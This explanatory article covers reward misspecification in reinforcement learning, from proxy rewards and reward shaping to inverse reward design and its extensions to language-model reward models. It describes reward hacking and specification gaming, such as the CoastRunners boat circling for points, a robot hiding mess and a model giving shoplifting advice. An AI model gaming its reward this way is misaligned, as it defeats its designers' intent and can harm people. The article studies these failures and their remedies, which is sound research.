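# Reward functions that work in training and fail in deployment, and how feedback repairs them

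## How a reward can look right in training and still be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A rule called the reward function scores what the agent does. A designer writes this rule by hand or fits it to human judgements, then checks it by observing how the trained agent behaves. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what the designer wants, serious enough that the highest-scoring behaviour is bad. The mismatch can stay hidden in the surroundings where the designer tuned the rule and appear only in new ones, such as a different building or road. Researchers have documented such failures since the late 1990s.

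### Rewards, policies and regret

An agent acts in an environment, which is in some state at each moment. For a delivery robot, the state is the layout of a yard and the robot's position in it. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

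A common kind of reward function is linear. The designer picks some features, meaning measured properties of behaviour, and gives each a weight. For a trajectory τ the reward is then

r(τ) = w · φ(τ),

where φ(τ) is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each value by its weight and add up".

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot measures steps taken, squares of grass crossed and whether the parcel arrives, and sets the weights at −1, −3 and +40. In her test yard, the straight route takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, and the paved route takes 10. The straight route earns 40 − 6 − 12 = 22 and the paved route earns 40 − 10 = 30, so the trained robot keeps to the paving and she is satisfied. But any grass weight below −1 would have produced the same behaviour in that yard. If the paved route takes 30 steps in another yard, the paved route earns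 10 and the straight route still earns 22, so the robot drives over the lawn. Perhaps the grass weight that matched her preferences was −50, but the test yard gave her no reason to find out. With that weight, the trip over the lawn is worth 40 − 6 − 200 = −166.

The reward she wrote is the proxy reward. The version with −50 is the true reward, the one that would express what she wants in every environment. (Many methods assume that such a function exists, and some researchers deny it.) The first yard is a training environment and the second a deployment environment. Regret measures the damage: it is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it for a policy π in a given environment as

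regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π),

where V is expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. With V computed from the true reward, the robot's regret is 0 in the first yard and 10 − (−166) = 176 in the second.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who cannot name the right weight can often say which of two trajectories they like better. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns such answers into scores. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p and puts the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the step from there to rewards: write each strength as the exponential of a score, and let the score be the reward R. Then

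P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that one option is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the option's reward is 1 point higher, and about 95% when it is 3 points higher.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to short film clips of an agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they cannot be compared, which removes the pair from the data. R is the undiscounted sum of rewards over the clip, which assumes that the person does not care when in the clip something happens. The paper compares the model to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward means adjusting it until the predicted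 probabilities match the answers. The usual loss, as *PrefMoE* (2026) gives it, is the cross-entropy −[y log P(A preferred) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred)], where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if B, and 0.5 for a tie.

Comparisons have the same problem as the designer in her yard. For a linear reward, the gap R(A) − R(B) equals w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so a feature with the same value in both clips cancels, and the answer gives no information about its weight. A thousand comparisons of trips through yards without puddles leave the puddle weight at its initial value. Even when a feature does vary, its weight may be poorly measured. In the test yard, a grass weight of −3 predicts that people choose the paved route 99.97% of the time, and a weight of −50 predicts that they always do. Telling the two apart would take thousands of answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this ambiguity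 formally, for both demonstrations and comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well.

### Writing, training, watching, revising

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and wrote to the researchers behind them. Eight teams described how they chose their reward weights, and all eight followed much the same process. They wrote a linear reward, trained an agent on it, looked at the result, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. Eight teams in one field is a small sample, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is widespread elsewhere. They knew of no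 research on its consequences.

The practice of repeatedly revising a reward is now called iterative reward design, and some of it is automated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward, now often with a language model writing the code. Even with this process, some policies scored highly through unnatural or even harmful behaviour.

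The loop checks the reward only through behaviour in the environments at hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment non-distinguishing when every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true reward. The first yard is of this kind, so a perfectly trained agent will never reveal the fault there, however often the designer runs the loop. More yards help only if, in at least one of them, some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the true reward. The same goes for held-out environments, which a designer keeps back from tuning in order to estimate performance in deployment. The robot would also pass in a held-out yard with a short paved detour.

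It isn't obvious which environments will expose a flawed reward, and how hard an environment looks can be a poor guide. In the experiments of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, an environment that a difficulty heuristic had rated easy.

Trial and error fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training as well as to the layout, as Knox and colleagues note. They suspect that designers then usually train the final agent for longer than any of the trial agents. This matters because a better optimiser can find faults that a worse one misses. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification through an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm can't find, while the weaker one settles for something closer to the intended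 behaviour. A reward may therefore pass its tests partly because the test agent was too weak to exploit its faults.

Knox and colleagues object to changing the reward's weights merely because the agent then drives better. They accept a change if watching the agent has taught the designer something about what she wants and she revises the reward to match.

### Four ways a new environment exposes the fault

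The simplest fault is a feature that the designer left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. Nobody would notice this fault in rooms without a vase. Leaving a feature out gives it a weight of zero, so an agent will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still damage electrical sockets or walls. In the best-known illustration, from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the missing feature is lava, which a robot's designer had never thought to include.

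Sometimes a reward relies on a feature only because it occurred together with another feature in the past. In a second experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two sensors agree about every square of the training map, so a designer can base the reward on either. On the test map the sensors disagree about some squares, and an agent that follows the reward as written heads for the wrong ones. An agent's own actions can also break the link between two features. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose success normally rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

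The lawn example shows a third fault, in which training never tests a trade-off in the range that matters. The reward function includes the right features, and each weight has the right sign, but the weights are the wrong size. Knox and colleagues found this fault in reward functions for driving. They compared a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the totals, seven gave a higher total reward to the trip that ended in a crash.

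For the other two they asked how much risk the reward would accept. The test looks for the success probability p at which gambling on a drive is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the return. Say staying parked earns 0, a full trip earns 100, and a crash halfway earns 50 for progress minus a penalty of 100. Then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is one third, and the reward favours driving even for a car that crashes on nearly two trips out of three. The figures are invented, but the published rewards were not reassuring. The most cautious of the nine would approve a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which they exempt from real-world standards.)

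Knox and colleagues discuss a reason for light crash penalties, which is that a heavy penalty can teach a beginner that it is safest never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Without that increase, a competent car will still be trading off progress against collisions using a penalty suited to a beginner in a simulator.

A new environment can also let an agent exploit a loophole that it couldn't exploit in training. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. In an office with nothing to hide a mess under, the robot has to clean. If there is a pile of dust sheets in the corner, it can cover the mess instead and earn the same reward with less work. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly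 catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they explain that this is probably because trial and error had caught and patched them. That seems plausible, but it is reassuring only about the roads used in the trials.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

An agent can do harm in a new environment even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It steered skilfully around obstacles but kept getting penalties,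 even though it could observe its own rewards, and it did worse than an agent moving at random.

The reward function was correct throughout, but training was consistent with two goals, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner". The agent's behaviour in the new setting fitted the second, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation. The term excludes cases where the agent just breaks down. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure to generalise but not the pursuit of a different goal.

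The lawn-crossing robot and the bot-following agent look alike from outside, since both behaved well in training and competently do the wrong thing afterwards. They differ in the reward they receive while doing it. The robot collects 22 points for crossing the lawn, more than the paved route would bring, so its reward function gives the damaging route the higher score. The agent following the anti-expert collects penalties.

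The repair depends on whether the fault is in the learned goal or in the reward. More varied training can fix goal misgeneralisation, because the correct reward discourages the wrong goal in the new situations. One proposal for the sphere agent was to train it with a wider range of partners. When the reward itself is faulty, more varied training reinforces the wrong behaviour. If the delivery robot were trained in a hundred large yards with a grass weight of −3, it would only cross lawns more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose method seeks out the layouts where a policy's regret is highest, acknowledge that they assume a reliable reward in those layouts, and that in practice the reward may be misspecified in these corner cases.

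*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, and sometimes it is unclear which one occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues describe this as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learned to be informative on innocent questions and did the same on harmful ones. But its raters were told during training to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. We can't tell which repair the model needed without knowing what reward that answer would have earned.

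### Early cases, 1998 to 2016

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the first well-known case. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Both are hard to learn from a reward that arrives only at the end, so they added smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

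Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple example in which an agent moves along a few positions in a row. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns a net 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. The agent then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit, so the total eventually exceeds the 100 points for reaching the goal.

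Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher one the nearer it lies to the goal. For a move from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With this bonus the best policies stay exactly the best policies. In Klassen's example (with γ = 1) the move forward still gains 3, but the move back now loses 3, so the round trip costs 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus. The general proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Adding F changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term depends on the state and not on the action, so whichever action was best in that state remains best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may produce a worse policy unless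 one knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless as well.)

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy of the underlying reward. If that reward ignores the vase, so does the shaped one. A potential cannot correct the weight on grass either, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The guarantee also requires designers to keep the shaping separate from the underlying reward, which they often fail to do. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping. They had studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the underlying reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. One of the 13 penalised changing lanes, which is reasonable on a quiet road but wrong when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably and the next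 lane is free.

Ng and colleagues took the underlying reward as given. Ten years later, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward to give an agent, a question now known as the reward design problem. They start with a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads to the highest expected fitness across those environments.

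One experiment tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal's fitness rose by one for every time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Rewards that tracked only fitness did poorly, and every reward that beat the best of them penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry, and it fell when the gap was larger or smaller. So the best reward for training can differ from the goal itself. It is also best only for a specified distribution of environments. The positions of food and water varied between worlds, but thirst always prevented eating, and the winning reward relied on that rule.

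Singh and colleagues studied how a well-chosen reward could help a limited agent learn. They assumed that the designer knows the fitness function and the environments, and can search for such a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later kept the framework but treated the designer as limited instead. Their designer has a true reward in mind, pictures one environment, and writes down a proxy that does well there.

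In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues described two results of a wrong objective: reward hacking and negative side effects, which are harms an agent does while pursuing its rewarded goal because the reward ignores them. They classified poor behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings separately, since it can occur even when the objective is correct. They also argued against treating bad rewards as individual designers' mistakes, because sensors show only part of the world and measures stop tracking success when agents optimize them heavily. These causes recur across tasks, so a general remedy might work for more than one.

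OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a well-known example. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it outscored human players by 20% on average.

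Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This fits the circling, since a potential-based reward would have cancelled the gain from each lap. But that change alone would not have been enough, because the agent would still have needed a reward for finishing the race, which, according to OpenAI, the score never directly provided. The fault was also easy to catch, because the lagoon was part of the training course and anyone watching could see the problem. If the agent had trained on a course without the lagoon, the same reward might have produced an ordinary race.

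## Treating the written reward as evidence (2017)

An agent that takes its written reward literally treats every weight in it as correct, including those that were never tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the agent should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the environment in which she tested the reward. Their method, inverse reward design, infers the true reward from the written reward and its training environment.

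"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a written reward to interpreting speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. What a speaker leaves out is informative only if she had a reason to mention it. Similarly, if a designer tests her robot on a map full of lava and gives lava no weight in the reward, she is probably indifferent to it, but we can't infer this if the map has no lava.

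The method assumes that the better a proxy reward makes the agent behave in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to choose it. This assumption covers only the environment she had in mind, which fits the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in research on self-driving cars.

### From one reward to many candidates

Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the proxy's weights and M the training environment. An agent that follows the proxy in M behaves in a certain way, with average feature values φ̃. The true return of that behaviour is w*·φ̃, and the assumption becomes

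P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

This has the same exponential form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that the designer is choosing among proxies and not among film clips. The number β measures how good she is at her job. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) · P(w*).

The prior, P(w*), is how plausible each set of true weights was before anyone saw the proxy. The result, the posterior, is how plausible each set is afterwards. The formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produced in training, so two proxies that lead to the same behaviour there provide the same evidence.

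To see what the agent can learn, suppose a route's features are its numbers of steps, grass squares and lava squares, in that order. The training map offers a dirt route with features (6, 0, 0) and a grass route with features (4, 3, 0). The designer has two proxies to choose from, one producing each route, and she picks the one that produces the dirt route. Four candidate sets of true weights are equally likely at first, and β = 1.

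| Candidate true weights | Return, dirt route | Return, grass route | Likelihood of her choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, 0) | −6 | −10 | 0.982 | 33.3% |
| (−1, −2, −10) | −6 | −10 | 0.982 | 33.3% |
| (−1, −2, +10) | −6 | −10 | 0.982 | 33.3% |
| (−1, +2, 0) | −6 | +2 | 0.0003 | 0.01% |

The likelihood in the first row is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−10)). The designer's choice almost rules out the candidate that favours grass. It doesn't distinguish between the other three because neither route crosses lava, so the agent learns nothing about whether lava is harmless, terrible or wonderful. The evidence about grass is weaker if the designer is less reliable. At β = 0.1, the candidate that favours grass keeps a probability of about 15%.

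### The expensive denominator

To compute each likelihood in the table, we had to divide by a sum over every proxy the designer could have written. In general this is an integral,

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(w̃′)) dw̃′,

where φ̃(w̃′) stands for the feature values of the behaviour that proxy w̃′ produces in training. Bayes' rule has a normaliser of its own, but it is the same for every candidate and comparisons can ignore it. Z̃(w) differs between candidates, so it has to stay.

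Without the division by Z̃(w), the agent would favour any candidate that adds the same amount of reward to every route. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel on both routes. Raising the weight on delivery from 0 to 40 multiplies exp(w·φ̃) by e⁴⁰, although the designer's choice of route is no evidence about that weight. Dividing by Z̃(w) cancels that factor.

The example had only two proxies. A real designer could write any list of numbers, and finding out how an agent would behave under each list requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried two approximations.

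The simpler one samples a limited number of proxies wᵢ, solves the planning problem for each to get feature values φᵢ, and replaces the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself, whose best behaviour has feature values φ_w:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ).

Copies of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this formula differently, which matters to anyone implementing it. The conference text omits β from the first term, and another copy omits the exponential as well. The formula above comes from an online version and must be the intended one, since the candidate's own term should have the same form as the rest. Without the exponential, the first candidate in the table would have a first term of −6 and a negative "probability".

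The other approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. It integrates over trajectories in the training environment instead of over proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(τ)) dτ)^β.

In effect, the agent works out what the proxy makes it do in training, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. The more skilled it assumes she is, the more demonstrations it counts. In the two-route example with β = 1, this gives the same result as the exact calculation, because each route corresponds to one proxy.

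### Why being uncertain is not enough

In deployment, the robot can take either an 8-step route on dirt (8, 0, 0) or a 4-step route that crosses two squares of lava (4, 0, 2).

| Candidate true weights | Return, dirt route | Return, lava route |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, 0) | −8 | −4 |
| (−1, −2, −10) | −8 | −24 |
| (−1, −2, +10) | −8 | +16 |
| (−1, +2, 0) | −8 | −4 |
| Average, weighted by the posterior | −8 | −4 |
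| Worst case | −8 | −24 |

An agent that maximises expected reward takes the lava route even though its posterior is sensible, because averaging a linear reward over candidates gives the same answer as using one reward with the average weights. Here the possible −10 and +10 cancel, so the average weight on lava is zero, the same as under a literal reading of a proxy with no lava penalty.

Averaging sometimes works. In the delivery robot's second yard, suppose grass weights of −3 and −50 are equally likely. The trip over the lawn is then worth 22 or −166, an average of −72, so the robot sticks to the paved route, which is worth 10. Averaging protects the lawn because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. We may have no reason to expect such an imbalance for something the designer never thought about.

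Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a set of weights wᵢ from the posterior and choose the trajectory

τ* = argmax over τ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(τ),

which is the one whose lowest return under any sampled candidate is highest. In the example this compares −8 with −24, and the robot takes the dirt route.

The robot would also take the dirt route if the unfamiliar squares held gold worth 10 points each, getting a return of −8 instead of +16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The evidence doesn't distinguish gold from lava, so a rule that avoids one must also avoid the other.

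In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik contrast methods that plan against an adversarial reward with methods that plan for the mean reward or the most probable one. A simple compromise would be to score each route by a weighted mix of its average and its worst case. In the example, the robot would then cross the lava only if the average counted for more than 80% of the score. The choice of weight depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the posterior doesn't determine.

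Caution also works only if the candidate rewards include one that penalises the danger. Without (−1, −2, −10) in the table, the lava route's worst case improves to −4, so even the worst-case planner drives across the lava.

An agent that has only a sample of candidate reward functions can plan for the candidate that is worst over a whole trajectory, or for the worst candidate at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square each of lava and ice, both new. One sampled candidate scores lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other has the signs reversed. The two squares add up to zero under either candidate, so a planner that judges whole routes does not penalize them. A planner that takes the worst case at each step scores them at −20. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because it only needs each terrain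 to be bad under some sampled candidate, while the whole-route version needs a single candidate that is bad for all of them.

### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning, unlike planning for the average, depends on where the features have their zero. Subtracting the lava route's features, (4, 0, 2), from those of both deployment routes changes nothing about the world. The lava route now has features (0, 0, 0) and is worth 0 under every candidate. The dirt route has features (4, 0, −2) and is worth −4, +16, −24 and −4 under the four candidates. The worst cases are now 0 for lava and −24 for dirt, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

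Under any one candidate, the subtraction changes both routes by the same amount, so the average still favours lava by 4 points. But the amount differs between candidates, which changes how the routes' worst cases compare. The option set to zero wins that comparison unless a rival beats it under every candidate.

The planner therefore needs a reference point, a quantity cᵢ that it subtracts from the return under each candidate wᵢ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

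- **The initial state.** Setting its features to zero makes staying put worth the same under all candidates, so a very uncertain robot tends not to move.
- **The behaviour in training.** Using φ̃ as the zero point makes the robot default to the mix of features it would have had in the training environment.
- **All available trajectories.** Here cᵢ is the logarithm of ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) dτ, which corrects for how much reward a candidate hands out overall.

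The behaviour in training performed best in their comparison. They put this down to the similarity between their training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like a familiar one. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

In the two-route example, measuring from the training route (6, 0, 0) gives worst cases of −2 for dirt and −18 for lava, so the robot avoids the lava. Measuring against all available trajectories gives about −24 for dirt and −16 for lava, so the robot crosses the lava. The lava route scores better here because it is shorter and because this reference point penalises missing a possible treasure in the same way as hitting a possible hazard. Calling a planner "risk-averse" is therefore not very informative without specifying how its losses are measured.

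### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design, one for each approximation of the normaliser. For each robot, they measured the fraction of runs in which it entered a lava square.

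In the two simple versions, the robot had ready-made features for terrain. One version tested side effects. The robot could detect lava, but none had appeared in training, so every weight on lava fitted the designer's choice equally well. The other was the two-sensor experiment, in which one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as target. A reward based on either sensor fitted the designer's choice equally well, and worst-case planning sent the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed.

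The two harder versions removed the feature for lava, since a designer who hadn't thought of lava would be unlikely to include one. Each type of terrain instead produced a list of 50 numbers, drawn at random around a typical value for that terrain, and the robot saw only the numbers. The designer intended a reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the first harder version, she fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the second, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to its output.

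The robot can avoid lava even though it has no feature for it. The three familiar terrains determine the weights only for the patterns of numbers they produce, and lava produces a different pattern. Candidate reward functions that score dirt, grass and target similarly can therefore give lava very different scores. Some of those scores are very low, so the worst-case planner avoids lava.

Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both simple versions. The results looked similar with raw observations, but every method did worse with a classifier, including the literal robot. The classifier must assign each lava square to one of three familiar categories, and there is a good chance that it labels at least one square as a target. The inference also suffers because the classifier removes some of the signs that a square is unfamiliar before the agent reasons about it.

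The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the results as bars without percentages. The scale goes up to 0.4 for the simple versions and 0.8 for the harder ones, so even the literal robot apparently avoided the lava in more than half of the simple runs. They also chose their planning method by comparing variants on the features of the two simple versions, which may have inflated the results there.

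No person wrote a reward for these experiments. The proxies were random in the simple versions, and the researchers fixed the values in the harder ones. The experiments therefore test whether the inference and the planner work when the assumption about designers holds, not whether it holds. One conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted the toy maps as illustrations but wanted to see a real task with a reward from a human. Another asked how to choose the prior, and a third asked what the error bars meant, which the published caption still doesn't explain.

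### What the method takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their environments are small, and the inference has to solve planning problems explicitly, which becomes a bottleneck as environments grow. Their rewards are linear, and the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives colour as an example of a bad choice of features. Suppose a square's reward is a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values. In the pictures of Lavaland, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. The target's reward must then equal the lava's plus the grass's. Any weights that make lava and grass bad also make the target bad, so the true reward isn't among the candidates and inference can't find it.

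The researchers also use a simple model of human error, in which the designer's mistakes are random. They planned to study systematic errors and run experiments with people. Real designers do seem to make systematic errors, such as setting crash penalties too low in driving rewards.

The assumption can also fail inside the training environment. The boat in CoastRunners misbehaved on its training course, so inverse reward design would count its circling as evidence that the designers wanted circling. A higher β, which represents more trust in the designers, would strengthen that inference. The method protects against situations the designer never had occasion to consider, but it makes things worse if she considered the wrong thing or handed over the reward without watching the result.

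### Later attempts to extend the method

Two papers from 2018 describe ways to get more evidence about the reward the designer intended. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and these are combined as separate observations of the intended reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the designer answers follow-up questions.

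Additional sources of evidence can contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her behaviour that she prefers cake, both with high confidence. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods for each candidate reward function. But any candidate that fits one source well fits the other very badly, so every product is tiny, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 is likely to give a meaningless result.

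Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, considers a wider range of rewards. It assumes that each of the two input rewards produces nearly optimal behaviour in training for some task reward, and it keeps rewards that fit behaviours between those two. In their example, four flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. A sensible assistant would consider rewards that favour each of the four flights, including the middle two, which neither her request nor her past bookings point to, and check with her before booking.

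Krasheninnikov and colleagues also explain why the inference is harder when the agent will act in a new environment. If the agent will stay in the kitchen where it learned to bake, two rewards that produce the same baking are interchangeable. In a different kitchen they may not be, so the range of candidates has to include the true reward itself. But a wide range can lose useful knowledge. If both sources favour using soap on the dishes, the agent should probably just use soap, though that confidence is misplaced if both are wrong in the same way. Their method and a more cautious variant balance these two risks differently. The tests used linear rewards in a toy environment, so they provide little evidence that the approach scales.

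Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, used a modified inverse reward design as a baseline in five kinds of gridworld, from 3×3 to 12×12 squares. They gave the user a slightly wrong picture of the map, for example by leaving out a movable walkway, and counted how many of the user's expectations about places to reach or avoid the robot violated. The averages ran from 0.9 to 6 violations per problem. This looks bad for inverse reward design, but it is weak evidence against the original. To save time they skipped the posterior altogether. They gave a positive reward to states that every optimal policy visits in the user's version of the map and a negative one to states that none visits, and then planned for that single reward. That removes both the uncertainty and the worst-case planning. The test does expose another assumption, that the designer knows what her training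 environment is like. (Mechergui and Sreedharan go further and argue that no single true reward need exist.)

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still listed the method's main obstacles as the computation needed for planning during inference and the simplified assumptions about rewards and environments.

Work on language models has since applied parts of this idea at a much larger scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model that represents its own uncertainty. It adds hidden non-negative factors to the Bradley-Terry model and keeps only a few active, to suppress false cues such as a response's length. A neural network estimates the factors directly from the language model's internal representations, which avoids a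 separate long calculation for each response. The paper reports much less over-optimisation of the learned reward and better robustness when the data change. However, its evidence is people's preferences between responses rather than a reward that a designer wrote for a known environment.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to a common procedure in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the best. A larger N makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate one of them. To try to keep the estimated reward at or below the true reward, the method lowers the scores of typical responses slightly and those of unusual responses much more. This is similar to avoiding lava because it is unfamiliar, and it has the same weakness, since an excellent response may be as unusual as one that exploits the reward model.

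Averaging is also still used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training several reward models and using the mean of their scores, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors peculiar to any one model. But as the lava example shows, a mean can hide serious disagreement. If half the models score a strange response at +10 and the other half at −10, the average is zero, which looks harmless.

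*IR³* (2026) also infers a reward, but from a finished language model. It assumes that training scaled the probability of each response in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is the reward to recover and β now controls how strongly the reward changes the model. The normaliser would again require a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the method contrasts responses from the trained model with responses from the original one. This avoids the calculation that made inverse reward design computationally demanding. Several rewards can still produce the same policy, as *IR³* acknowledges, and the method does not require recovering the exact one used in training.

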